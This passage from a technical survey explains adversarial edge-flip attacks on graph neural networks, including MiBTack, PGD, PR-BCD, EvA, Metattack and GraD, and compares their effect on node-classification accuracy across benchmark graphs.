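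Each flip in a greedy search builds on the ones before, so one run with a budget of 20 flips also contains the attacks for every smaller budget. An attacker who wants to use as few flips as possible can stop as soon as the model misclassifies the target.

### A separate budget for each node

MiBTack, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, searches for the smallest number of flips that changes the target's class. Most attacks instead search for the most damaging set of flips within a fixed budget, which leaves some targets correctly classified and pushes others much further than necessary. MiBTack is a direct attack and assumes that the attacker knows the victim's parameters.

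MiBTack uses projected gradient descent, which adjusts a value between 0 and 1 for every possible flip at the target, and it changes the budget as it goes:

1. Find a promising wrong class by trying a one-flip attack towards each of them, and start from the best one.
2. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin.
3. Reduce the values until at most as many as the current budget are above zero.
4. Turn every value above zero into a whole flip and check the model's prediction.
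5. If the model misclassifies the target, lower the budget by one flip or 10%, whichever is more. If not, raise it by the same rule.
6. Repeat from step 2 with smaller and smaller steps, and keep the smallest set of flips that worked.

A budget of 20 thus falls to 18 after a success or rises to 22 after a failure, and the search repeatedly crosses the decision boundary. Unlike a greedy attack, it can drop an early flip.

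The first step is included because the most probable wrong class on the clean graph may not be the easiest to reach. For one Cora node, the model gave the true class a probability of 0.857 and the two most probable wrong classes 0.055 and 0.036, a difference too small to show which class is easiest to reach.

Zhang and colleagues tested the search by replacing it with a greedy one. They attacked 250 random test nodes per graph on a GCN with fixed weights, and every version of the attack succeeded on all of them. The table shows the total number of flips.

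| Graph | Greedy search | MiBTack | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 14% |
| CiteSeer | 484 | 444 | 8% |
| PolBlogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 4% |
| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 3% |

Greedy search used more flips than MiBTack on every graph, but the difference is modest. On Cora, greedy search used 1.54 flips per node and MiBTack used 1.32, and about 60% of that saving disappears if MiBTack skips the first step. Zhang and colleagues expect the biggest gains on PolBlogs, because its nodes need many flips and a greedy attack's errors accumulate. MiBTack does save the most flips there, 77, but the saving is among the smallest as a share of the total. Early mistakes don't seem to compound much in a direct attack on one node, which is consistent with the strong results of Greedy Brute Force.

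Because every attack succeeds, the number of flips also measures how robust each node is, without the arbitrary cap that distorts the average number of modified links. Nodes with more neighbours needed more flips, as in earlier work, but many nodes needed fewer than half as many flips as they had neighbours.

The smallest successful attack is fragile because it leaves the target barely across the boundary, and retraining the model can move the target back. Zhang and colleagues therefore require a larger negative margin before they count an attack as successful. As they raised the requirement from 0 to 0.20, the share of targets that a retrained model still classified correctly fell towards zero, and the number of flips rose.

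## How can many edge flips be optimised at once?

A greedy attack fixes one flip before choosing the next. This works well against a single target, but an attack on a whole graph may involve hundreds of flips, and one that looked good early can turn out to be a poor use of the budget. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Xu and colleagues gives every possible flip a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together, so it can raise a flip's value in one step and lower it later.

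### Fractional flips

The attack describes a set of flips by a vector s with one entry for each pair of nodes, where 1 means "flip this pair" and 0 means "leave it alone". If S is the same vector arranged as a symmetric matrix, the changed graph is

A′ = A + C ∘ S

The symbol ∘ means that two matrices are multiplied entry by entry. An entry of C is +1 where the attacker could add an edge and −1 where the attacker could remove one. Xu and colleagues then relax the problem by letting each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 gives an absent edge a weight of 0.3 and reduces an existing edge's weight to 0.7. A GCN can compute with such weights, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry of s.

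Fractional flips can do more damage than real ones. In the one-layer example from the earlier sections, an attacker with a budget of one flip can link the target to p, which leaves a margin of +0.019, or to q, which leaves −0.039. If he could add one third of the link to p and two thirds of the link to q, the margin would be −0.067. Splitting the budget lowers the margin further because the first part of each link does the most harm. The final graph can contain only whole edges, so the attacker loses some of this gain when he converts the fractional links. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this loss, which they call the relaxation error.

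The same example shows why taking many small steps helps. A single-gradient attack would choose p, but small steps let the attack move most of the budget to q as p's derivative shrinks.

### The loss, the step and the projection

Xu and colleagues minimise a loss summed over the attacked nodes, and they try two versions. The first is the negative cross-entropy, ln(p_y), which falls as the probability of the true class falls. The second adapts a loss that Carlini and Wagner used against image classifiers in 2017:

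f = max{ p_y − max_{c ≠ y} p_c , −κ }

This is the classification margin, with a floor at −κ. If κ is 0, the loss for a node stops changing as soon as the model misclassifies it, and the attack stops optimising for that node. The attacker doesn't have the test labels in these experiments, so the attack uses the classes that a pre-trained model predicts.

Each step moves s a little way against the gradient:

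a = s − η × gradient

The attack takes 200 steps, with step size η = 200/√t at step t. After each step, the projection replaces a with the nearest vector whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most the budget. If clipping the entries to this range leaves their sum within the budget, the projection does only that. Otherwise, it subtracts the same number μ from every entry before clipping, with μ chosen so that the clipped entries sum to exactly the budget.

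For example, take three possible flips with values (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) and a budget of 1. The values sum to 2.1, which is 1.1 over budget, so μ is 1.1/3, or 0.367. The projection gives (0.533, 0.433, 0.033). Dividing every value by 2.1 would also meet the budget, but the result, (0.429, 0.381, 0.190), is farther from the starting point and gives more of the budget to the weakest flip.

If the third value were 0.2 instead, the same calculation would give μ = 0.3 and push that value down to −0.1. The attack would have to raise it to 0, making the sum 1.1. The correct shift is 0.35, which gives (0.55, 0.45, 0). With millions of entries, nobody knows in advance which ones will reach zero, so Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection. They start with an interval that must contain μ, test its midpoint, keep the half that contains μ, and repeat. In the first example, the interval runs from −0.6 to 0.9,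 and 20 halvings would narrow it to a width of about a millionth.

### Back to whole edges

After the last step, the attacker treats each value as the probability of making that flip. The attacker then draws 20 random sets of flips, discards those that exceed the budget, and keeps the most damaging one.

With the values (0.533, 0.433, 0.033), about a quarter of the draws contain no flip, another quarter contain too many, and the remaining half contain exactly one, usually the first or the second. In the p-and-q example, the values of one third and two thirds produce the link to q alone in four draws out of nine. The attacker is therefore almost certain to see that set at least once in 20 draws, and keeps it because it is the most damaging set within the budget.

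All 20 draws could in principle exceed the budget, so Geisler and colleagues replace the first draw with the largest-valued flips, as many as the budget allows.

### When the model retrains

PGD assumes that the model's weights stay fixed. For a model that retrains on the changed graph, Xu and colleagues propose a min-max attack, which alternates between two kinds of step:

1. Update the model's weights to reduce its errors on the current, partly changed graph.
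2. Update the flip values by one PGD step against the new weights.

The attacker looks for flips that still do damage after the model has adapted to them. Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning attack Meta-Self has the same aim but uses meta-gradients, which the next section explains.

Xu and colleagues compared these attacks on a GCN, using 1,000 test nodes per graph and limiting edge changes to 5% of the number of edges. Their greedy baseline is a version of Meta-Self that doesn't retrain the model, and DICE makes random changes guided by class labels. The table gives the percentage of test nodes misclassified, averaged over five splits.

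| Attack | Fixed model, Cora | Fixed model, CiteSeer | Retrained model, Cora | Retrained model, CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | | |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | | |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 | | |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | | |
| PGD, margin | 27.8 | 37.1 | | |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Min-max, margin | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

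Against the fixed model, PGD with the cross-entropy loss raised the error on Cora by 9.8 percentage points, while the greedy attack raised it by 7.0. Against the retrained model, min-max was about a point ahead of Meta-Self on Cora and level or behind on CiteSeer. Xu and colleagues warn that the retrained weights come from the min-max procedure and may be poorly trained, so some of the retrained model's errors may not be due to the flips.

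They also used PGD to train a more robust GCN, attacking the current model at each training step and then updating its weights on the attacked graph. This adversarial training reduced the error under attack on Cora from 28.0% to 22.0%, with no loss of accuracy on the clean graph. But Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that most of the improvement came from also training the new model on labels that an earlier model had predicted for the test nodes from the clean graph. Without those labels, adversarial training could make a GCN less robust.

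### Optimising a random block at a time

PGD stores a value and a derivative for every pair of nodes, so it has the same memory problem as the dense gradient attacks. Geisler and colleagues noticed that the final solution can contain no more flips than the budget, so nearly all of the stored values end up at zero. Their attack, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), only ever stores a block of them:

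1. Draw a random block of node pairs and give each a value close to zero.
2. Run the model with these fractional flips, and compute derivatives for the pairs in the block only.
3. Take a gradient step and project onto the budget, as in PGD.
4. Replace the pairs whose value is zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the values are still above zero, keep the larger half and replace the rest.
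5. After a set number of steps, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the current block with smaller and smaller steps.
6. Go back to the step with the highest loss and sample whole flips from its values.

Useful pairs stay in the block, and new candidates replace the rest. On Cora-ML, a block of 500,000 pairs covers about an eighth of the 3.9 million possible pairs. On OGB-arXiv, which has 14.3 billion pairs, a block of three million replaced completely in each of 500 steps would still reach only about a tenth of them. Geisler and colleagues found that block size hardly mattered on small graphs. On larger ones, a small block weakened the attack, though running it for longer could help. The attack can work without considering most pairs, probably because many are nearly interchangeable. The attacker could link a paper to any of thousands of papers on other topics.

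Their second attack, Greedy R-BCD (GR-BCD), also draws random blocks but makes whole flips straight away. It divides the budget evenly over the steps and, at each step, flips the pairs in the current block with the largest derivatives. It needs no learning rate, and its block can be smaller than the budget. Its weakness, common to greedy attacks, is that it rarely reverses a flip.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after each attack changed 10% of the edges. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

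| Attack | Dense version | Block version |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, by gradient | 64.1% | 62.2% (GR-BCD) |
| PGD | 66.2% | 64.5% (PR-BCD) |

Accuracy on the clean graph was 82.7%. Both block versions were slightly stronger than the dense attack they replace.

On OGB-arXiv, training the model and attacking all the graph's nodes took less than two minutes. On Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes whose dense adjacency matrix would take 24 TB, the attack ran on a single 32 GB graphics card. Changing about 2% of the edges in Products brought accuracy below 60%, the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges.

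PR-BCD can also attack a single node if the block contains only pairs that include the target. With a budget of half the target's degree, it fooled a GCN on 65% of Cora-ML targets, while SGA fooled it on 51%. SGA did worse partly because it selects its flips using a linear surrogate, whereas PR-BCD used the GCN itself. But PR-BCD also led by 57% to 43% when the victim was the kind of linear model SGA uses as its surrogate. Geisler and colleagues suspect that SGA loses strength by searching only a small subgraph.

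*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts PGD and PR-BCD to multigraphs, in which several edges can join the same two nodes, as when one account pays another repeatedly. PGD needs a variable for every edge-node pair here, so the paper also uses PR-BCD with blocks of edges and a random subset of nodes for each edge.

### Choosing a loss for a global attack

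The choice of loss function matters more in a global attack than in a targeted one, because it also determines which nodes the attack uses its flips on.

The table shows how strongly each loss responds to a small drop in the true class's score, assuming only two classes and measuring each node's margin in raw scores before softmax. The attack uses more of its budget on nodes with higher values.

| Margin of the node | −3 | −1 | +0.2 | +1 | +3 |
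|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin, κ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy responds most to nodes that the model already misclassifies with confidence. Pushing such a node further raises the loss but leaves accuracy unchanged. When Geisler and colleagues used cross-entropy to attack PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, much of that budget went to nodes that were misclassified before the attack. In some of their runs, the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its clean level.

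The Carlini-Wagner loss ignores misclassified nodes but treats all correctly classified ones alike, so an attack using it may use flips on confident nodes without changing their class. An attacker who wants to reduce accuracy should begin with the nodes closest to the decision boundary, because they need the fewest flips. Geisler and colleagues prove that this order is optimal if the nodes don't affect one another and a smaller margin always means fewer flips are needed. Neither condition holds exactly in a real graph, but they found one flip was always enough to make a GCN misclassify the 22.9% of Cora-ML nodes with the smallest margins.

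They considered two replacements for the usual losses. Masked cross-entropy averages the cross-entropy over only the nodes that the model still classifies correctly. The tanh margin is

tanh( max_{c ≠ y} z_c − z_y )

where z_c is the raw score of class c. It responds most strongly at the boundary and hardly at all to nodes far away on either side. The next table compares the losses on a GCN for Cora-ML with a budget of 10% of the edges. It shows the accuracy after the attack, which was 82.7% on the clean graph.

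| Loss | Greedy, by gradient | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Masked cross-entropy is the best loss for the greedy attack, but because of the projection it gives PGD no advantage over ordinary cross-entropy. Once a node is misclassified, the masked loss has no gradient for it, so the flips responsible gain nothing from the next gradient step. The projection still subtracts μ from every value, including theirs. A flip with a value of 0.5 that loses 0.05 per step reaches zero after ten steps. The model then classifies the node correctly again, and the node must be attacked again. Geisler and colleagues saw nodes swing back and forth across the boundary this way. The tanh margin still has a gradient just past the boundary, so it pushes the node to a safe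 distance and keeps it there.

In these results, whether PGD beats the greedy attack depends on the loss. PGD is ahead with cross-entropy, as Xu and colleagues found, but the greedy attack is slightly ahead with the tanh margin and far ahead with masked cross-entropy. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the tanh margin increased PGD's damage from 10.7 to 16.5 points. This increase is larger than the gap between PGD and the greedy attack with either of those losses.

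The tanh margin's advantage is largest at small budgets. With a budget of 1% of the edges, PGD reduced accuracy by 3.0 points using the tanh margin and by 1.2 using cross-entropy. At a budget of 10%, however, cross-entropy was slightly stronger against Soft Median GDC, a defended model that gives less weight to unusual neighbours.

### Limits on each node

A global budget allows very heavy changes around single nodes, so Gosch, Geisler and colleagues developed LR-BCD, which adds a per-node limit to PR-BCD. In its final step, LR-BCD goes through the candidate flips from the highest value to the lowest, makes a flip only if both of its ends are still within their limits, and stops when the global budget runs out. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested both attacks on a GCN for Cora-ML with a 10% budget. PR-BCD reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 58.5% and LR-BCD reduced it to 64.4%, so the per-node limit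 made the loss of accuracy about a quarter smaller.

### Searching without gradients

Akhondzadeh and colleagues doubt that the relaxation leads to good solutions at all. EvA, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, works on whole flips throughout. It is a genetic algorithm, which improves a collection of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random change. Each candidate is a list of flips that uses up the budget, and the collection, called the population, usually holds 1,024 of them:

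1. Fill the population with random lists of flips that touch the attacked nodes.
2. Apply each list to the graph, run the victim model, and record its accuracy.
3. Keep the best lists. To choose parents for new ones, draw two lists at random and take the more damaging one.
4. Cut two parents at random positions and join alternate pieces into a new list.
5. Replace about 1% of the flips with new random ones that touch an attacked node the model still classifies correctly.
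6. Repeat from step 2, usually 500 times.

EvA needs only the model's predictions, so it can use accuracy as its objective. For a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and doesn't show which failed attempts came close, so EvA uses the tanh margin instead.

The main comparison uses Cora-ML and a GCN trained without the test nodes. The GCN's accuracy was 81.1% before any attack, and the table gives its accuracy after each one. The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the test nodes, not of all edges in the graph.

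| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

At a 10% budget, the attacker probably has about 150 flips for 281 test nodes. With those flips, PR-BCD caused about 63 additional errors and EvA caused about 110.

In an ablation at the same budget, a genetic attack with cross-entropy as its objective and unrestricted random changes left 76.9% accuracy, much weaker than PR-BCD. Restricting the random changes as in step 5 reduced this to 68.8%, switching the objective to accuracy alone reduced it to 48.3%, and doing both gave the 42.0% in the table. So genetic search is not strong by itself, and most of the gain came from using accuracy as the objective. But PR-BCD already used a good substitute for accuracy, the tanh margin, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect that it also gets stuck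 in solutions that no small step can improve.

### What EvA costs

An EvA run with 1,024 candidates and 500 steps evaluates the model on about 512,000 changed graphs, while PR-BCD takes 600 gradient steps with the settings in the comparison. EvA saves time by combining many changed graphs into one large disconnected graph and running the model on all of them at once, but this takes more memory. The storage needed for each candidate grows only with its number of flips.

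On PubMed, the two attacks performed about equally well with less than a minute each. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, while PR-BCD's performance stayed almost constant. All these experiments ran on an H100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. An attacker who can only query someone else's model would struggle to hide hundreds of thousands of queries, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues accept that the number of queries EvA makes can be unrealistic.

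### How far gradient attacks are from the best solution

On Cora-ML, PR-BCD missed the best attack by at least 16.5 points of accuracy at a 10% budget. The true gap is probably larger, since EvA found better solutions whenever it had a larger population, which suggests that it hadn't reached the optimum either. An attack gives only a lower bound on how far accuracy can fall, and an upper bound would require a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no set of flips within the budget changes a prediction.

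The size of the gap varies a lot, though. When the GCN trained on the whole graph, including the test nodes, the two attacks were within two points of each other at budgets of 15% and 20%. When each node's change was limited, EvA led LR-BCD by 8 points at a 10% budget, half its lead over PR-BCD without such a limit. The main comparison also doesn't include GR-BCD, which was 2.3 points stronger than PR-BCD against the undefended GCN in Geisler and colleagues' experiments.

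On OGB-arXiv, with a budget of 1% of the edges, PR-BCD was slightly stronger than EvA, reducing accuracy to 66.3% compared with EvA's 66.9%. EvA took the lead only after Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the test nodes into groups and attacked them one after another, each with its share of the budget, which reduced accuracy to 61.1%. The same division made PR-BCD much stronger, though not as strong as EvA. Both kinds of attack therefore lose some of their strength on large graphs because they search too large a space at once.

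For single targets, the results are consistent with gradients not capturing interactions between flips. PR-BCD did better than EvA with one flip, where there are no interactions, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips per target, PR-BCD failed on 16 Cora-ML nodes and EvA failed on two.

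## How do attacks corrupt the training itself?

Most of the attacks described so far choose edges against a model whose weights stay fixed during the search, but in a poisoning attack each flip also changes the weights. An attacker who plans against the old weights may pick flips that retraining makes harmless and miss flips that do harm only by corrupting the training. Zügner and Günnemann addressed this in 2019 with Metattack, which differentiates through the whole training run with respect to the graph.

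### One problem inside another

The attacker's problem has two levels:

maximise over A′: J(A′, θ*), where θ* minimises L_train(A′, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L_train is its loss on the labelled nodes, and J measures the damage the attacker wants to do, such as the loss on the unlabelled nodes. The usual budget applies. The inner problem is the victim's training, so the attacker has to predict the result of training on every graph he considers. On Cora, choosing a single flip by scoring every candidate exactly would take about 3.7 million training runs.

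As a simple example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and a paper's margin is w times its smoothed feature, the degree-weighted sum from the earlier one-layer examples. Only one paper, ℓ, has a label. Its surroundings match those of the target in those examples, so its smoothed feature is 1. Training is one gradient step on the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)), starting at w = 0 with step size 2, so the trained weight equals ℓ's smoothed feature. A test paper t in another part of the graph also has a smoothed feature of 1, and both papers belong to the class with positive margins.

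| Links added to ℓ | Trained weight | Margin of ℓ | Loss on ℓ | Margin of t | Loss on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| q | −0.039 | 0.002 | 0.69 | −0.039 | 0.71 |
| p and q | −0.782 | 0.611 | 0.43 | −0.782 | 1.16 |

After the attacker links ℓ to q, the model misclassifies t and every other paper with a positive smoothed feature, although no edge near t has changed. If the weight had stayed at 1, adding this edge would not have affected t.

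### The meta-gradient

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the step size, that someone normally chooses before training. Researchers sometimes tune them by differentiating the result of training with respect to the setting. Zügner and Günnemann treat the graph as a hyperparameter and tune it to make the result worse. If training takes T steps of gradient descent with step size α, then

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α × ∂L_train(A, θ_t)/∂θ_t

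The final weights θ_T depend on A through every one of these steps. The derivative of the damage therefore has two parts:

meta-gradient = ∂J/∂A + ∂J/∂θ_T × dθ_T/dA

The first part is the direct effect, with the weights held fixed, and is the only part that an attack such as FGA computes. The second is the effect through the weights. It builds up step by step:

dθ_{t+1}/dA = dθ_t/dA − α × d/dA [ ∂L_train(A, θ_t)/∂θ_t ]

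The sum begins at zero because the starting weights don't depend on the graph. Each training step then adds the change that an edge makes to that step's update. Part of that change comes directly from the edge, and part comes from the edge's effect on the weights in earlier steps.

In the example, the direct effect of the link from ℓ to q on t's loss is zero. The effect through the weight is −0.269 × 1 × (−1.284) = 0.345, where the factors are, in order, the derivative of t's loss with respect to its margin, t's smoothed feature, and the derivative of the weight. The link to p scores higher, at 0.367, but flipping it would leave the weight at +0.019 and t correctly classified. The meta-gradient accounts for training but still extrapolates from a tiny change to a whole flip.

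### The attack loop

Metattack uses the linearised GCN as its surrogate and makes one flip at a time:

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and predict the classes of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start again from random weights and train for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Compute the damage J and differentiate it back through all 100 steps.
4. Multiply each entry of the meta-gradient by 1 − 2A_ij, which reverses the sign for existing edges.
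5. Make the highest-scoring flip that leaves no node without edges and passes Nettack's degree test.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so he can't use their true loss as J. The Meta-Train variant uses the loss on the labelled nodes instead, on the assumption that a model with a high training error will probably generalise badly. The table above shows how this can fail. After the link to q, adding the link to p would push t's margin much further down, but would let the model fit ℓ better. The training loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.43, so an attacker trying to maximise it would see the second link as counterproductive.

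Meta-Self, the other variant, computes the loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the classes predicted in step 1 as their labels. The surrogate still trains only on the true labels.

### Cheaper approximations

Differentiating back through the training takes time and memory. In timings published in 2023, Meta-Self needed 210 seconds on Cora for a budget of 5% of the edges, or about 0.8 seconds per flip. Zügner and Günnemann say an ordinary graphics card can handle graphs of up to about 20,000 nodes. Attacking a model that already trains on attacked graphs would take far more time and memory, because the attacker would have to differentiate through many attacks in each training run. Mujkanovic and colleagues left such defences out of their study partly for this reason.

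The simplest shortcut is the first-order approximation, which trains the surrogate and then ignores how changing an edge would change the trained weights. It would score the link from ℓ to q as having zero effect on t.

The second shortcut, which the 2019 paper calls A-Meta, computes the ordinary gradient at each training step, treating the current weights as fixed, and adds up the results. It can use the training loss, the loss on the unlabelled nodes or half of each (A-Meta-Both). It avoids second derivatives and doesn't have to keep the training history. The weights take up only about 2 million numbers on Cora-ML, against 7.9 million in the gradient matrix, so most of the memory saving probably comes from not storing intermediate results.

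### How much accuracy the victim loses

Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes, trained a GCN on each poisoned graph and measured the percentage of unlabelled nodes it misclassified. The table gives the results for a budget of 5% of the edges, or about 400 flips on Cora-ML, 190 on CiteSeer and 840 on PolBlogs.

| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
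| First-order | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| DICE | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 31.9 | 11.9 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The first-order attack did almost nothing and was weaker than DICE's random changes on all three graphs. Metattack therefore works because of the effect through the weights. A-Meta shows that the attacker doesn't need to compute that effect exactly, though neither version in the table was reliable on every graph.

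The damage grew quickly with the budget. These are the results for Meta-Self:

| Graph | Clean | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 17.0 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
| CiteSeer | 28.5 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 38.6 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.4 | 22.5 | 26.1 |

With 1% of the edges changed, the attack had little effect on the two citation graphs. At 10%, Meta-Train overtook Meta-Self on Cora-ML (37.3%) and PolBlogs (28.7%), so self-training is not always better. Having to guess the labels did little to weaken the attack. A version that knew all the true labels was stronger than Meta-Self on PolBlogs at 5%, slightly weaker on CiteSeer and clearly weaker on Cora-ML.

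With 10 training steps instead of 100, Meta-Self became weaker on CiteSeer and PolBlogs but stronger on Cora-ML, where it raised the GCN's error to 29.7%. The attack is less dependable when the attacker sees only part of the graph. In a test where the attacker knew 30% of the nodes, the error rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on CiteSeer.

On CiteSeer, changing 5% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 65.4%, below that of logistic regression on the node features alone. The features-only model's accuracy must therefore lie between those figures, so the original edges can't have been adding more than about six points.

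### Bad weights, not a bad graph

Zügner and Günnemann then tested whether poisoning does its damage through the trained weights or through the altered graph used at prediction time. They changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and trained one GCN on the clean graph and another on the poisoned one. The weights from the clean graph lost very little accuracy when run on the poisoned graph, while the weights from the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one. The attack therefore did its damage mainly by corrupting the training.

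In the last section, Meta-Self did less damage than PGD to a GCN with fixed weights because the edge flips that ruin training are mostly different from those that fool a trained model.

The attack also harmed methods unlike the surrogate. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from random walks through the graph and ignores the node features. On PolBlogs, a 5% budget raised its error from 5.3% to 59.0%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the dataset's two classes. On CiteSeer, its error didn't rise.

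### Spending the budget on nodes that can still change

Meta-Self measures damage by cross-entropy, which weights each node by 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the node's label. This favours nodes the model already misclassifies. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* that this weighting traps a greedy poisoning attack in a cycle in which each flip at such a node lowers p and raises the node's weight again.

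Liu and colleagues' attack, GraD, multiplies each node's loss by p and treats that factor as a constant, which cancels the 1/p in the gradient. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of the probabilities p directly. GraD otherwise keeps the linear surrogate, the predicted labels and the greedy loop. Liu and colleagues write the gradient as if the trained weights were fixed, but GraD took nearly as long as Meta-Self (200 seconds against 210 on Cora), so the code probably differentiates through training as well.

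The new objective favours nodes near the decision boundary, where the derivative of p with respect to the class scores is largest, although they describe it as giving all nodes equal importance. With two classes, the derivative is 0.25 at a margin of zero, 0.20 at a margin of 1 on either side and 0.05 at a margin of 3. The tanh margin of Geisler and colleagues has a similar shape.

The table gives the accuracy of a GCN after each attack changed 5% of the edges. It includes AtkSE, the same group's 2022 attack, which corrects errors in the gradient itself.

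| Graph | Clean | Meta-Self | AtkSE | GraD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| CiteSeer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 55.8% |
| PolBlogs | 95.4% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 69.5% |

GraD did between 15% and 75% more damage than Meta-Self. It also beat AtkSE on three of the four graphs, so a one-line change to the loss increased the damage there more than AtkSE's set of corrections did. The AtkSE figures come from a separate paper, but the clean accuracies are identical, which suggests the victim models were the same.

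GraD's lead was less consistent against other kinds of graph network. Against GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GraD lowered accuracy on PolBlogs to 70.8%, compared with 83.4% for Meta-Self, but the two were level on CiteSeer. Against GraphSAGE on PolBlogs, Meta-Self was stronger by 1.9 points.

### Poisoning first, then evading

An attacker who can change the graph before training can often change it again afterwards, as on a public social network. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) splits one budget of edge flips equally between the two stages. The sequential attack poisons the graph, lets the model train and then uses the remaining flips for an evasion attack. The joint attack runs a trial evasion attack inside every poisoning step, so that the poisoning also makes the model more vulnerable to the later evasion attack. Both use PR-BCD,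 which the paper adapts to poisoning by differentiating through training.

The experiments used 20 labelled nodes per class for training and 10% of the nodes for testing, and allowed edge flips numbering up to 5% of the graph's edges. The table gives a GCN's accuracy, and its last column shows the result for the better of the two combined attacks.

| Graph | Clean | Evasion only | Poisoning only | Combined |
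|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78% | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| CiteSeer | 68% | 41% | 40% | 38% |
| PubMed | 78% | 41% | 12% | 3% |
| Cora, test nodes added after training | 75% | 42% | 68% | 30% |
| CiteSeer, test nodes added after training | 67% | 41% | 62% | 33% |

These drops are much larger than Metattack's at the same percentage because the budget covers the whole graph but the attack has to change only a tenth of the nodes. On Cora it allows about 264 flips for 271 test nodes. (It may allow twice as many, since the paper's edge counts list every edge in both directions.)

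On PubMed, poisoning alone pushed the GCN's accuracy well below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. The model learns from only 60 labelled papers there, and the attack budget allows roughly 37 edge flips for each.

Combining poisoning with evasion helped most when the test nodes joined the graph after training. In that setting, poisoning alone did little, but it made the model easier to fool, and the later evasion attack lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points more than evasion alone.

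The combined attack beat pure poisoning in every comparison, but it didn't always beat pure evasion. Against GAT on Cora, accuracy fell to 22% under evasion alone but only to 29% under the combined attack. An attacker who can divide the budget freely can always put all of it into evasion, so this result reflects the fixed equal split or an imperfect search. Erdogan and colleagues found little difference between the joint and sequential attacks, and running the trial evasion for longer didn't help. Most of the benefit seems to come from attacking twice.

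Retraining can also help the attacker in targeted attacks. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, a single flip by Nettack on Cora succeeded 26.7% of the time against fixed models and 32.6% of the time after retraining, averaged over four kinds of network.

### Victims that read the text

Cora's features record only which words a paper contains. Newer systems pass the paper's text to a language model and give the graph network the resulting list of numbers. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested whether these features protect against poisoned edges. They combined eight ways of producing the features with three networks (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE), for 24 victim models. They attacked single nodes with Nettack, SGA and NAG-R, which is another gradient attack on the target's neighbourhood. They attacked whole graphs with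 Metattack, DICE and PGA, which concentrates its budget on vulnerable nodes.

The graphs were Cora, PubMed, and samples of an Amazon co-purchase network and of Tape-arxiv23, a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 or later. The table gives a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. E5-Large, a text-embedding model, was among the most robust of the eight options.

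| Graph | Word features, clean | Word features, attacked | E5-Large, clean | E5-Large, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.6% | 84.4% | 80.6% |
| PubMed | 86.2% | 74.1% | 93.1% | 84.7% |
| Amazon sample | 66.0% | 63.8% | 85.0% | 83.2% |
| Tape-arxiv23 sample | 57.7% | 51.0% | 73.1% | 70.0% |

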